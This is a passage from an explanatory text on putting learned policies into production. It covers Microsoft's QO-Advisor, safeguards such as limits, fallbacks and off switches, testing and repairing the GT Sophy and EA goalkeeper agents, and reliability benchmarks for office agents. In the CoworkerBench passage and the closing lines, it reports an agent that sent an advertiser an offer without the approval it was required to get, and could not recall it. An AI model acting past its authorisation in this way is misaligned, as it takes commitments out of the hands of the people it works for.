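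SCOPE is Microsoft's internal system for processing very large amounts of data. Its optimizer uses 256 rules to build query plans, and engineers can turn some of these rules on or off. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which learns when to turn those rules on or off. QO-Advisor works on jobs that recur with new data, which make up more than 60 percent of all SCOPE jobs.

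QO-Advisor uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one step. The algorithm is given a description of the job, takes one action and receives one reward. On average, about ten rules can affect a given job's plan. Ten rules allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but QO-Advisor changes at most one rule, so it has only 11 options (ten single changes or no change). Changing only one rule also makes it easy to find and undo a change that goes wrong.

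Every suggestion passes through several checks before a customer's job uses it:

1. The optimizer compiles the job with the changed rule. In one test, 14 percent of the suggestions failed here because the optimizer could not produce a plan.
2. QO-Advisor drops the suggestion if the optimizer expects the new plan to be more expensive.
3. The most promising jobs run outside the production system with the old and new plans.
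4. A simple statistical model predicts from that run whether the gain will last. The suggestion goes into use only if the model predicts a saving of at least 10 percent in processing time.

The test runs are necessary because the optimizer's estimates are unreliable. More than 40 percent of the jobs whose estimated cost fell sharply ran slower. A single test run isn't reliable either. When the team ran the same jobs ten times with identical settings, running time varied by over 5 percent for more than 90 percent of them. The team therefore judged plans by total processing time, which fluctuates less. Of the jobs that passed the final check in one test, 91 percent saved processing time.

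Zhang and colleagues tested 70 jobs with accepted suggestions before release. Total processing time fell by 14.3 percent, total running time by 8.9 percent and the number of computing containers by 52.8 percent. Some jobs got worse: one used 15 percent more processing time, and another took about 45 percent longer to finish. The gain for the whole system is much smaller, because only about 5 percent of jobs typically have an accepted suggestion. If those jobs are of average size, the saving is about 0.7 percent of all processing time.

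Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for some SCOPE jobs in November 2021, but it is unclear whether the system is still in use. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025) describes it in the present tense. However, its recommendations came from Azure Personalizer, a Microsoft service that was due to close on 1 October 2026, according to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*. Microsoft may have moved QO-Advisor to another service or shut it down.

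Tian, who works at Microsoft, reports that companies still hesitate to use learned query optimizers, partly because of the cost of training, the difficulty of finding faults and the risk that some queries will suddenly run slower. Tian considers it more practical to adjust the existing optimizer (a "pacemaker") than to replace it (a "heart transplant").

### Limits, fallbacks and off switches

Any team that combines learned and hand-written parts can restrict which actions the learned part may take. If a policy assigns a probability to each action, the program can set the forbidden ones to zero and rescale the rest:

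new probability of an allowed action = old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all allowed actions

Suppose the paddle agent chooses up with probability 0.5, down with 0.3 and stay with 0.2, and the paddle is already at the top. Forbidding "up" raises the probabilities of down and stay to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The same limit should apply during training, or the agent will practise with choices it won't have later.

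A limit can also apply to the combined effect of many actions. Each of MLGO's inlining decisions is harmless on its own, but a policy that inlined at every opportunity could make a program so large that later stages of compilation became very slow. Trofin and colleagues therefore set a hard cap on how many instructions inlining may add to each unit of code.

A fallback returns control to the old method when the learned one fails, so the system must be able to detect failure. This is simple in a database. Tian describes how Microsoft's SQL Server records how long each plan takes and can return to the last good plan if a new one is slower. A game might check whether a helicopter has moved closer to its waypoint in the past 30 seconds, but by then it may be upside down between two buildings, where the hand-written controls can't recover it. Sestini and colleagues list the handover between policies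 in a behaviour tree as an unsolved problem.

Keeping a fallback also means maintaining the old code. That takes little work for a compiler heuristic that others still use, but a studio that adopted a learned goalkeeper to get rid of a sprawling state machine would still have to update it as the game changed.

The simplest safeguard is a switch that turns the learned part off. LLVM uses its hand-written heuristic unless an engineer selects the network with a command-line option. If the network causes problems in one part of a program, an engineer can go back to the heuristic or an older network for that part alone. Trofin and colleagues intended this for times when a release is about to go out and nobody has time to retrain the network. For a game on players' consoles, the studio would need to operate the switch remotely, or players would have to wait for an update.

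### The case for training everything together

Hand-written parts also limit what learning can achieve. A goalkeeper that has learned perfect positioning still concedes if the hand-written saving code makes it dive too late. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing only one rule per job limits how many plans QO-Advisor can improve.

Chen and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measure how much engineers' choice of inputs can limit a search. They had a language model write new inlining heuristics for LLVM as ordinary code, test them and improve the best ones. One search could use only 38 measurements that engineers had prepared for neural networks, while the other could request any information from the compiler. The restricted search improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. After a day and a half, it had reduced the size of a program by 4.27 percent, compared with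 5.23 percent for the other.

Parts developed separately may also fail to work well together. The Battlefield 6 soldier learned to reach a destination and avoid obstacles, but its reward did not depend on hitting anyone, so training did not encourage it to pause for a clear shot or stay behind cover while reloading. Sestini and colleagues cite work in which training several leaves of a behaviour tree together improved performance, but they regard joint training within a partly hand-written system as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues were similarly unsure whether the gains from SCOPE's learned components would add up when the components were combined.

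The best-known game agents avoid this problem because they are trained end to end, meaning that one learned system handles everything from observation to action. Examples are AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human play in StarCraft II, and GT Sophy, which became part of a commercial game. But GT Sophy only has to race, which is one continuous task with a few controls, while a soldier in Battlefield has to walk, shoot, drive and fly. Sestini and colleagues argue that end-to-end training takes too much research and time for most games. Nobody seems to have built both an end-to-end agent and a combined one for the same commercial game, so their argument rests mainly on the resources that training requires, and it will weaken if training comes to require fewer.

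Another way to combine learning with readable code may be to have a language model write the heuristics, as Chen and colleagues did. Their best heuristic reduced the size of more than ten Google programs by an average of 8.79 percent, compared with 8.52 percent for the neural network. It has 143 lines, while LLVM's hand-written version has 2,115, though that version also has to make programs fast. Engineers can read and edit the new heuristic like any other code. Facebook did something similar when it replaced its video-streaming neural network with a linear formula.

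This approach suits decisions that a few clear rules can capture and a computer can score. When Chen and colleagues optimized for faster programs instead of smaller ones, the measurements were noisier and each test took longer. Two searches from scratch failed to beat the hand-written heuristic, and a third, which started from the best earlier result, beat it by only 0.61 percent. Rules for flying a helicopter are even harder to write down.

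## Testing before release and repair afterwards

Training usually produces many saved versions of a policy, and a team has to choose one to release. The version with the highest average reward can still fail in ways that customers would notice at once.

### Why a high average is not enough

Two helicopter policies can have the same average score even if one crashes too often to be released. Suppose one policy earns about 80 points on every flight, while the other earns 90 on nine flights out of ten and −10 on the tenth, when it crashes. Both average 80 points per flight, because 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10 = 80.

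Rarer failures barely affect the average. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes training a single policy to drive all 552 cars in Gran Turismo 7. It treats laps of 1,800 seconds or more as incomplete and counts them separately from lap times. If 551 cars took 120 seconds and one never finished, entering 1,800 seconds for the failure would raise the average by only three seconds. Someone who saw only the average would think the policy was slightly slow and miss the car that can't complete a lap.

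More tests help, but slowly. As a rule of thumb, if an agent passes n random tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than 3/n of the time. After 2,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 670. According to Sestini and colleagues, EA SPORTS FC 24 had up to 21 million players a week. If each played one match and one match in 10,000 went badly wrong, 2,100 people a week would see it.

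Policies with similar scores can also behave differently. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a racing game in which one training run produces aggressive drivers and another produces polite ones. Both might win the same share of races, so a team that compared only wins could release an aggressive driver by accident.

### Eight tasks in a row

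An agent that succeeds at each task 90 percent of the time will complete eight independent tasks in a row only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To complete all eight 90 percent of the time, it would need a success rate of 98.7 percent on each task.

This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard and that results are independent. Repeated runs of the same task don't fit these assumptions, because an agent tends to succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organizations for a working day and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2 percent of single runs.

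| Result over three runs | Expected if all runs were independent and equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 32% | 50.0% |
| Passed at least once | 97% | 84.0% |

The agent always passed half of the tasks, never passed 16 percent, and was inconsistent on the remaining third. A company could safely give the agent the tasks it always passed, but would first have to run every task several times to identify them.

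In one of the inconsistent tasks, the agent managed a television schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show. It needed the sales manager's approval before offering the advertiser a new slot. It waited for approval in one run. In the other two, it wrote the email easily but failed because it made the offer without approval. Across all models, more reasoning reduced failures to act by 30 percent, but failures to hold back by only 10 percent.

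These tasks are harder than an ordinary office day because Barres and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four models had failed. They also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion.

An agent's rank by average success can differ from its rank by dependability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks from business workflows. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6 percent in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3 percent, but second on tasks solved every time, at 46.9 percent. A company that can check each result and try again might prefer Kimi-K3, while one that acts on the first result should prefer GPT-6 Astra.

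Repeating an identical task still leaves out some of the variety of real work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) instead reports results on ten versions of each type of task in ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage internal requests. A web agent using GPT-5.4 completed 69.4 percent of the tasks, but it completed all ten versions for only 15.2 percent of task types. The most consistent web agent, which used a Claude model, reached 77.9 and 48.4 percent on the same two measures.

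Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that unclear instructions can also make an agent's results inconsistent, and they recommend letting agents ask what the user means. An agent told to "tidy up" a spreadsheet, for example, might delete empty rows one day and change the fonts the next. Even an agent that always succeeds may take different steps each time, which complicates audits, or cost a different amount, which complicates budgets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring both kinds of variation.

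*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) warns that this repetition is expensive. Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks make 10,140 attempts per model. At 55 cents per attempt, which is within the range others have measured for web tasks, testing one model would cost about $5,600.

### How Sony chose which GT Sophy to release

The version of GT Sophy that became permanent in November 2023 covered more than 340 cars on nine tracks, or over 3,000 combinations. Each car could also use nine kinds of dry-weather tyre, which brings the total to more than 27,000. Sony AI describes how its team narrowed down the candidates:

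1. They discarded policies that failed minimum requirements, such as a maximum number of collisions per test race or a maximum lap time.
2. From the rest, they kept every policy that no other policy beat on all measures at once.
3. They put these through longer tests, including races with every car.
4. Experts at Polyphony Digital drove against them under various conditions and reported what needed to improve.
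5. They excluded the cars that even the best policies could not drive reliably.

The policies that remain after the second step are called the Pareto front. Suppose policy A laps in 118 seconds with three collisions per race, B in 120 seconds with one, and C in 121 seconds with two. C drops out because B is faster and has fewer collisions. A and B stay, and a person has to decide whether saving two seconds a lap is worth two extra collisions per race.

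This filter gets weaker as the number of measures grows, because almost every policy is good at something. If 100 policies had random, unrelated scores, about five would remain with two measures and about 14 with three. Minimum requirements can rule out a policy that crashes constantly but would otherwise remain because it is the fastest.

Testing all the cars by hand could have taken Polyphony Digital hundreds of hours, so Sony's researchers automated the tests and ran them on more than 1,000 PlayStations. At ten minutes per combination of car and track, 3,060 combinations would take 510 hours on one console and about 40 minutes on 1,000. In one kind of test, GT Sophy started last and had to pass as many of the game's built-in drivers as possible. In another, it drove all 20 cars in a race. The cars were identical, so each one was surrounded by others of the same speed.

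Patrick MacAlpine, one of the researchers, called the move into the game "in many ways more challenging" than beating the world's best players. That seems believable, because the released agent had to cope with players of every level in hundreds of cars. The races against the champions involved a few cars and tracks and four expert opponents, whom the team could prepare for.

A team that produces new policies every week can't run the full set of tests on all of them. Morrill and colleagues, who also worked at Sony AI, developed a method for finding a small set of tests that gives nearly the same scores as a large one. They tried it on one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7 against 46 opponents (43 trained policies and three built-in drivers). The method usually chose the same two opponents. One was about average, so races against it split the candidates roughly in half. The other was weak, so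 races against it exposed the worst candidates, while the best ones won almost every time. Races against these two opponents identified the same three strongest policies as races against all 46.

The small test was less accurate when the score also included a penalty for collisions, so it may be harder to judge from a few races how well a policy avoids collisions than how fast it drives. The test also helps only with ranking policies, and finding the one car that a policy cannot drive still requires testing every car.

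### Testing the goalkeeper in three ways

Sestini and colleagues tested their football goalkeeper with automatic shots, with human players and with a set of situations written by experts. They also measured its success in the final phase of its training scenarios.

| Test | Learned goalkeeper | Built-in goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the final training scenarios | 90.0% | 82.6% |
| Saves in 2,000 automatic shots | 73.5% | 65.6% |
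| Saves against an experienced player | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Goals conceded to the same player (lower is better) | 25.3% | 29.1% |
| Expert-written tests passed | 91.5% | 94.0% |

The training scenarios favour the learned goalkeeper, since it practised on them. The automatic test is fairer because no one designed either goalkeeper around its shots. In this test, a single striker shoots from random positions, with random power, at random points in the goal. It measures ordinary saves well, but it includes no passes or corner kicks and could easily miss a rare weakness. If one shot in 10,000 exposed a fault, 2,000 shots would have only an 18 percent chance of including such a shot.

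EA (2026) advertises a 10 percent improvement in saves. In the automatic test, the new goalkeeper's save rate is 7.9 percentage points higher than the old one's, a relative increase of 12 percent.

The expert-written tests cover 344 situations that designers consider critical. Each test sets the starting positions and speeds of the players and ball, then checks for one particular response. For example, if a striker threatens the right-hand post, the goalkeeper must move towards it. If the goalkeeper is stranded far from the goal, it must run back. When a tester finds a new problem, the team adds a test to catch the same mistake in later versions.

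On average, the learned goalkeeper failed about 29 of these tests and the built-in one about 21. Sestini and colleagues expected this, because designers wrote the tests for the built-in goalkeeper. A test that requires a step to the right will fail a goalkeeper that would have saved the shot in another way. But some of the 29 failures may be real weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. To find out which, somebody has to watch each one and decide whether to change the goalkeeper or the test.

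In their 2026 paper, Sestini and colleagues write that methods for testing learned characters are essential for winning designers' trust but are underexplored.

### Repairing one weakness and damaging another

Testers found several situations in which the learned goalkeeper did badly. Sestini and colleagues chose three especially difficult ones, called A, B and C here, and tried to repair them by fine-tuning, meaning further training aimed at part of the agent's behaviour. They worked on one situation at a time:

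1. They built a practice scenario from the situation.
2. They trained new networks for 200,000 steps, a third of the length of the original training.
3. Half of each training batch came from the new scenario and half from the stored steps of earlier training.
4. Afterwards, they added the new steps to the store and moved on to the next situation.

The table shows how often the goalkeeper succeeded after each round.

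| | Before repair | After training on A | After training on B | After training on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training scenarios | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Situation A | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Situation B | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Situation C | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

Training on A almost tripled the goalkeeper's success rate there but eliminated what little skill it had in B. Training on B fixed that but lowered the success rate in A by seven points. The last round raised the rate in C by 14 points and lowered it in B by 11, so the average hardly changed. C is so difficult that Sestini and colleagues consider 14 percent close to the best possible result.

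The average also gives every row the same weight, although some situations would come up more often than others in a real match. If B comes up twice as often as C, the last round probably made the goalkeeper worse, and the studio should release the version from before that round. The table leaves out the 344 expert tests, which a studio would want to repeat after each round to check whether the goalkeeper had become worse in other situations.

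The networks start again from random weights, so the new goalkeeper can learn about corner kicks or long shots only from the old, stored steps. These steps preserved most of its general ability, which fell by only 1.4 points over the three rounds.

But each repair is less protected as the store fills up. While the agent is learning situation B, B supplies half of each batch. In the next round, if every round stores one entry per training step, B's 200,000 steps are a fifth of a store of one million. The store supplies half the batch, so B's share falls to about 10 percent. The agent also no longer practises B, so it can't discover that a new habit fails there. This can't be the whole explanation, because A had the same share in the last round and lost only 1.4 points. The best positions in B and C may also conflict.

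Sestini and colleagues also tried putting old and new steps into one store and sampling from it at random. After 10,000 new steps, fewer than 2 percent of the samples would come from the new scenario. This version learned situation A more slowly and did not reach the same success rate within 200,000 steps. The comparison shows that sampling equal shares of old and new steps speeds up the repair, but not how much forgetting it prevents, since nobody trained a version without old data.

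### Four hours to fix an exploit

Once a game is on sale, its players test it more thoroughly than anyone else. In a football game, an exploit might be a run or a type of shot that beats the goalkeeper almost every time. Random tests may rarely include it, but players look for such weaknesses and tell one another about them, so a situation that was rare in testing can soon decide many matches.

Sestini and colleagues therefore allow about four hours of training to correct a released goalkeeper, compared with a whole night to train a new one. They report that the method above takes two to four hours, depending on the exploit. In their 2025 paper, the figure was three to six hours per round.

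They warn that repeated repairs bring diminishing returns and increase the risk of forgetting. A team might sensibly use a quick repair for an urgent problem, then add its scenario to the full training programme and retrain overnight when time allows. The goalkeeper could then practise all the situations in the same run.

The four hours cover only training. Someone first has to notice the exploit, reproduce it and build a scenario, and after training the team has to test the new policy and deliver it to players. The whole process can take much longer. On 28 October, Output Lag's *EA FC 27's first gameplay patch lands mid-November* (2026) reported that EA was still investigating goalkeeper positioning in its newest football game, while fixes for several other problems were due more than two weeks later. The article doesn't say whether the learned policy caused the positioning problem.

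Hand-written behaviour is often easier to repair, because a programmer can add a rule or change a number. Some FC 26 players wasted time by repeatedly passing back to their goalkeeper. According to Operation Sports' *FC 26 Patch 1.5.3 to Address Rare Goalkeeper Issue*, EA responded by making the goalkeeper kick the ball out of play when this happens. EA's *Title Update v1.4.0 Pitch Notes* (2026) lists a change to the reaction times of computer-controlled defenders.

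### Changing GT Sophy's driving without retraining it

Another way to avoid forgetting is to leave the policy's weights unchanged and correct its actions while it runs. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with GT Sophy 1.0 in Gran Turismo Sport. The agent often cut across the grass because it could keep the car stable there. The researchers wanted it to stay on the track without losing much speed.

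They first trained a second network to predict how the car would move. The method then repeats these steps as the car drives:

1. GT Sophy's policy and the prediction network together produce a plan for the next few moments.
2. The method makes many variations of the plan by adding small random changes to the controls.
3. The prediction network estimates where each variation would take the car, and the method gives it a score.
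4. The method blends the variations, with far more weight on the high-scoring ones, and uses the result to control the car.

Apart from a correction for the random changes, the score of a plan is

sum over the plan's steps of γᵗ · [new reward + ω · log π(action | situation)]

The new reward penalizes leaving the track. The second part measures how likely GT Sophy's original policy π would be to choose the action, and ω sets its weight. If the policy gives one action a value of 1 and another a value of 0.01, their logarithms are 0 and −4.6. The method will therefore choose the less likely action only if it avoids a large enough penalty. This preserves GT Sophy's racing skill without requiring the original reward. When the researchers left out the second part, the car failed to complete a lap, because it could stay on the track by standing still.

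They compared the method with Residual-SAC, which trains a new policy on top of the old one.

| Version | Laps of data | Lap time | Steps off the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GT Sophy 1.0 | – | 117.8 s | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI | About 2,000 | 123.3 s | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI with further data | About 2,100 | 122.9 s | 4.4 |
| Residual-SAC | 2,000 | Could not finish a lap | – |
| Residual-SAC | More than 80,000 | 130.0 s | 0.9 |

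Sony AI says this change takes as few as 100 laps, compared with 80,000 for the other method. Both figures appear in the paper, but the 100 laps cover only the final adjustment and leave out about 2,000 that the prediction network had already needed. With those included, the method used about 38 times less data, not 800 times less. At two minutes a lap, 2,100 laps take about three days on one console, while 80,000 take nearly four months.

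The smaller figure may be fair for later changes. The prediction network describes the car, so a team could probably reuse it if a designer asked for gentler braking. But a physics update would make the network outdated.

Residual-SAC left the track less often than Residual-MPPI but drove seven seconds slower, so the better choice depends on how strict the rule is. Residual-MPPI also moves much of the computation from training to the finished game. If it considers 500 plans of 15 steps each, it makes 7,500 predictions per decision. If each prediction took 170 microseconds, the time EA's goalkeeper takes per decision, running them one after another would take 1.3 seconds. A graphics processor can calculate many predictions at once, but the game may leave little of the processor's capacity free.

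### Releasing in stages, monitoring and going back

A company can also limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by releasing an agent gradually. Sony AI first offered GT Sophy for a limited time in February 2023, with only four combinations of car and track. The permanent version followed nine months later. From July 2024, game updates extended it to more cars and tracks, typically two tracks at a time.

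The first stage was useful as a test. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told GTPlanet that it was the team's first chance to see how the network performed inside the game. Players also reported odd behaviour, which the researchers examined to improve training. Because the event was temporary, a poor agent would have been in the game only for a limited time.

In its *October Feedback Update* (2025), EA said that after releasing its football game it followed players' comments on its feedback site, Discord and social media. It had released three updates in the first month. Comments arrive quickly, but they come from people who care enough to write, so a studio also needs measurements from ordinary matches. In December, EA's *FC 26 Holiday Update* (2025) announced changes to the goalkeepers. Players had complained about how goalkeepers dealt with first-time shots, which a striker takes without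 controlling the ball first, and EA saw the same weakness in its own data. The update corrected a fault that sometimes made goalkeepers react poorly.

It is unclear whether that fault lay in the learned positioning or in the hand-written code that makes the save. A team has to know which before it can repair such a system. If the goalkeeper stood in the wrong place, the policy needs more training. If the goalkeeper stood in the right place but dived late, more training would only teach the policy to compensate for a bug in the hand-written code. The game would therefore have to record the policy's observations and actions, as well as whether the ball went in.

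If a new policy makes matters worse, the quickest remedy may be to roll back to the previous version. An old policy takes little storage, as the goalkeeper's network is only about 1.2 megabytes. But the rest of the game may have changed, so a studio that wants a dependable rollback should test the old policy on the new build before releasing the update. Sony AI's history of GT Sophy describes gradual releases but no return to an older policy.

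Rolling back an agent that handles business tasks changes only its later actions. In one of the failed television runs, the agent tried to withdraw its offer to the advertiser, but the email had already arrived.
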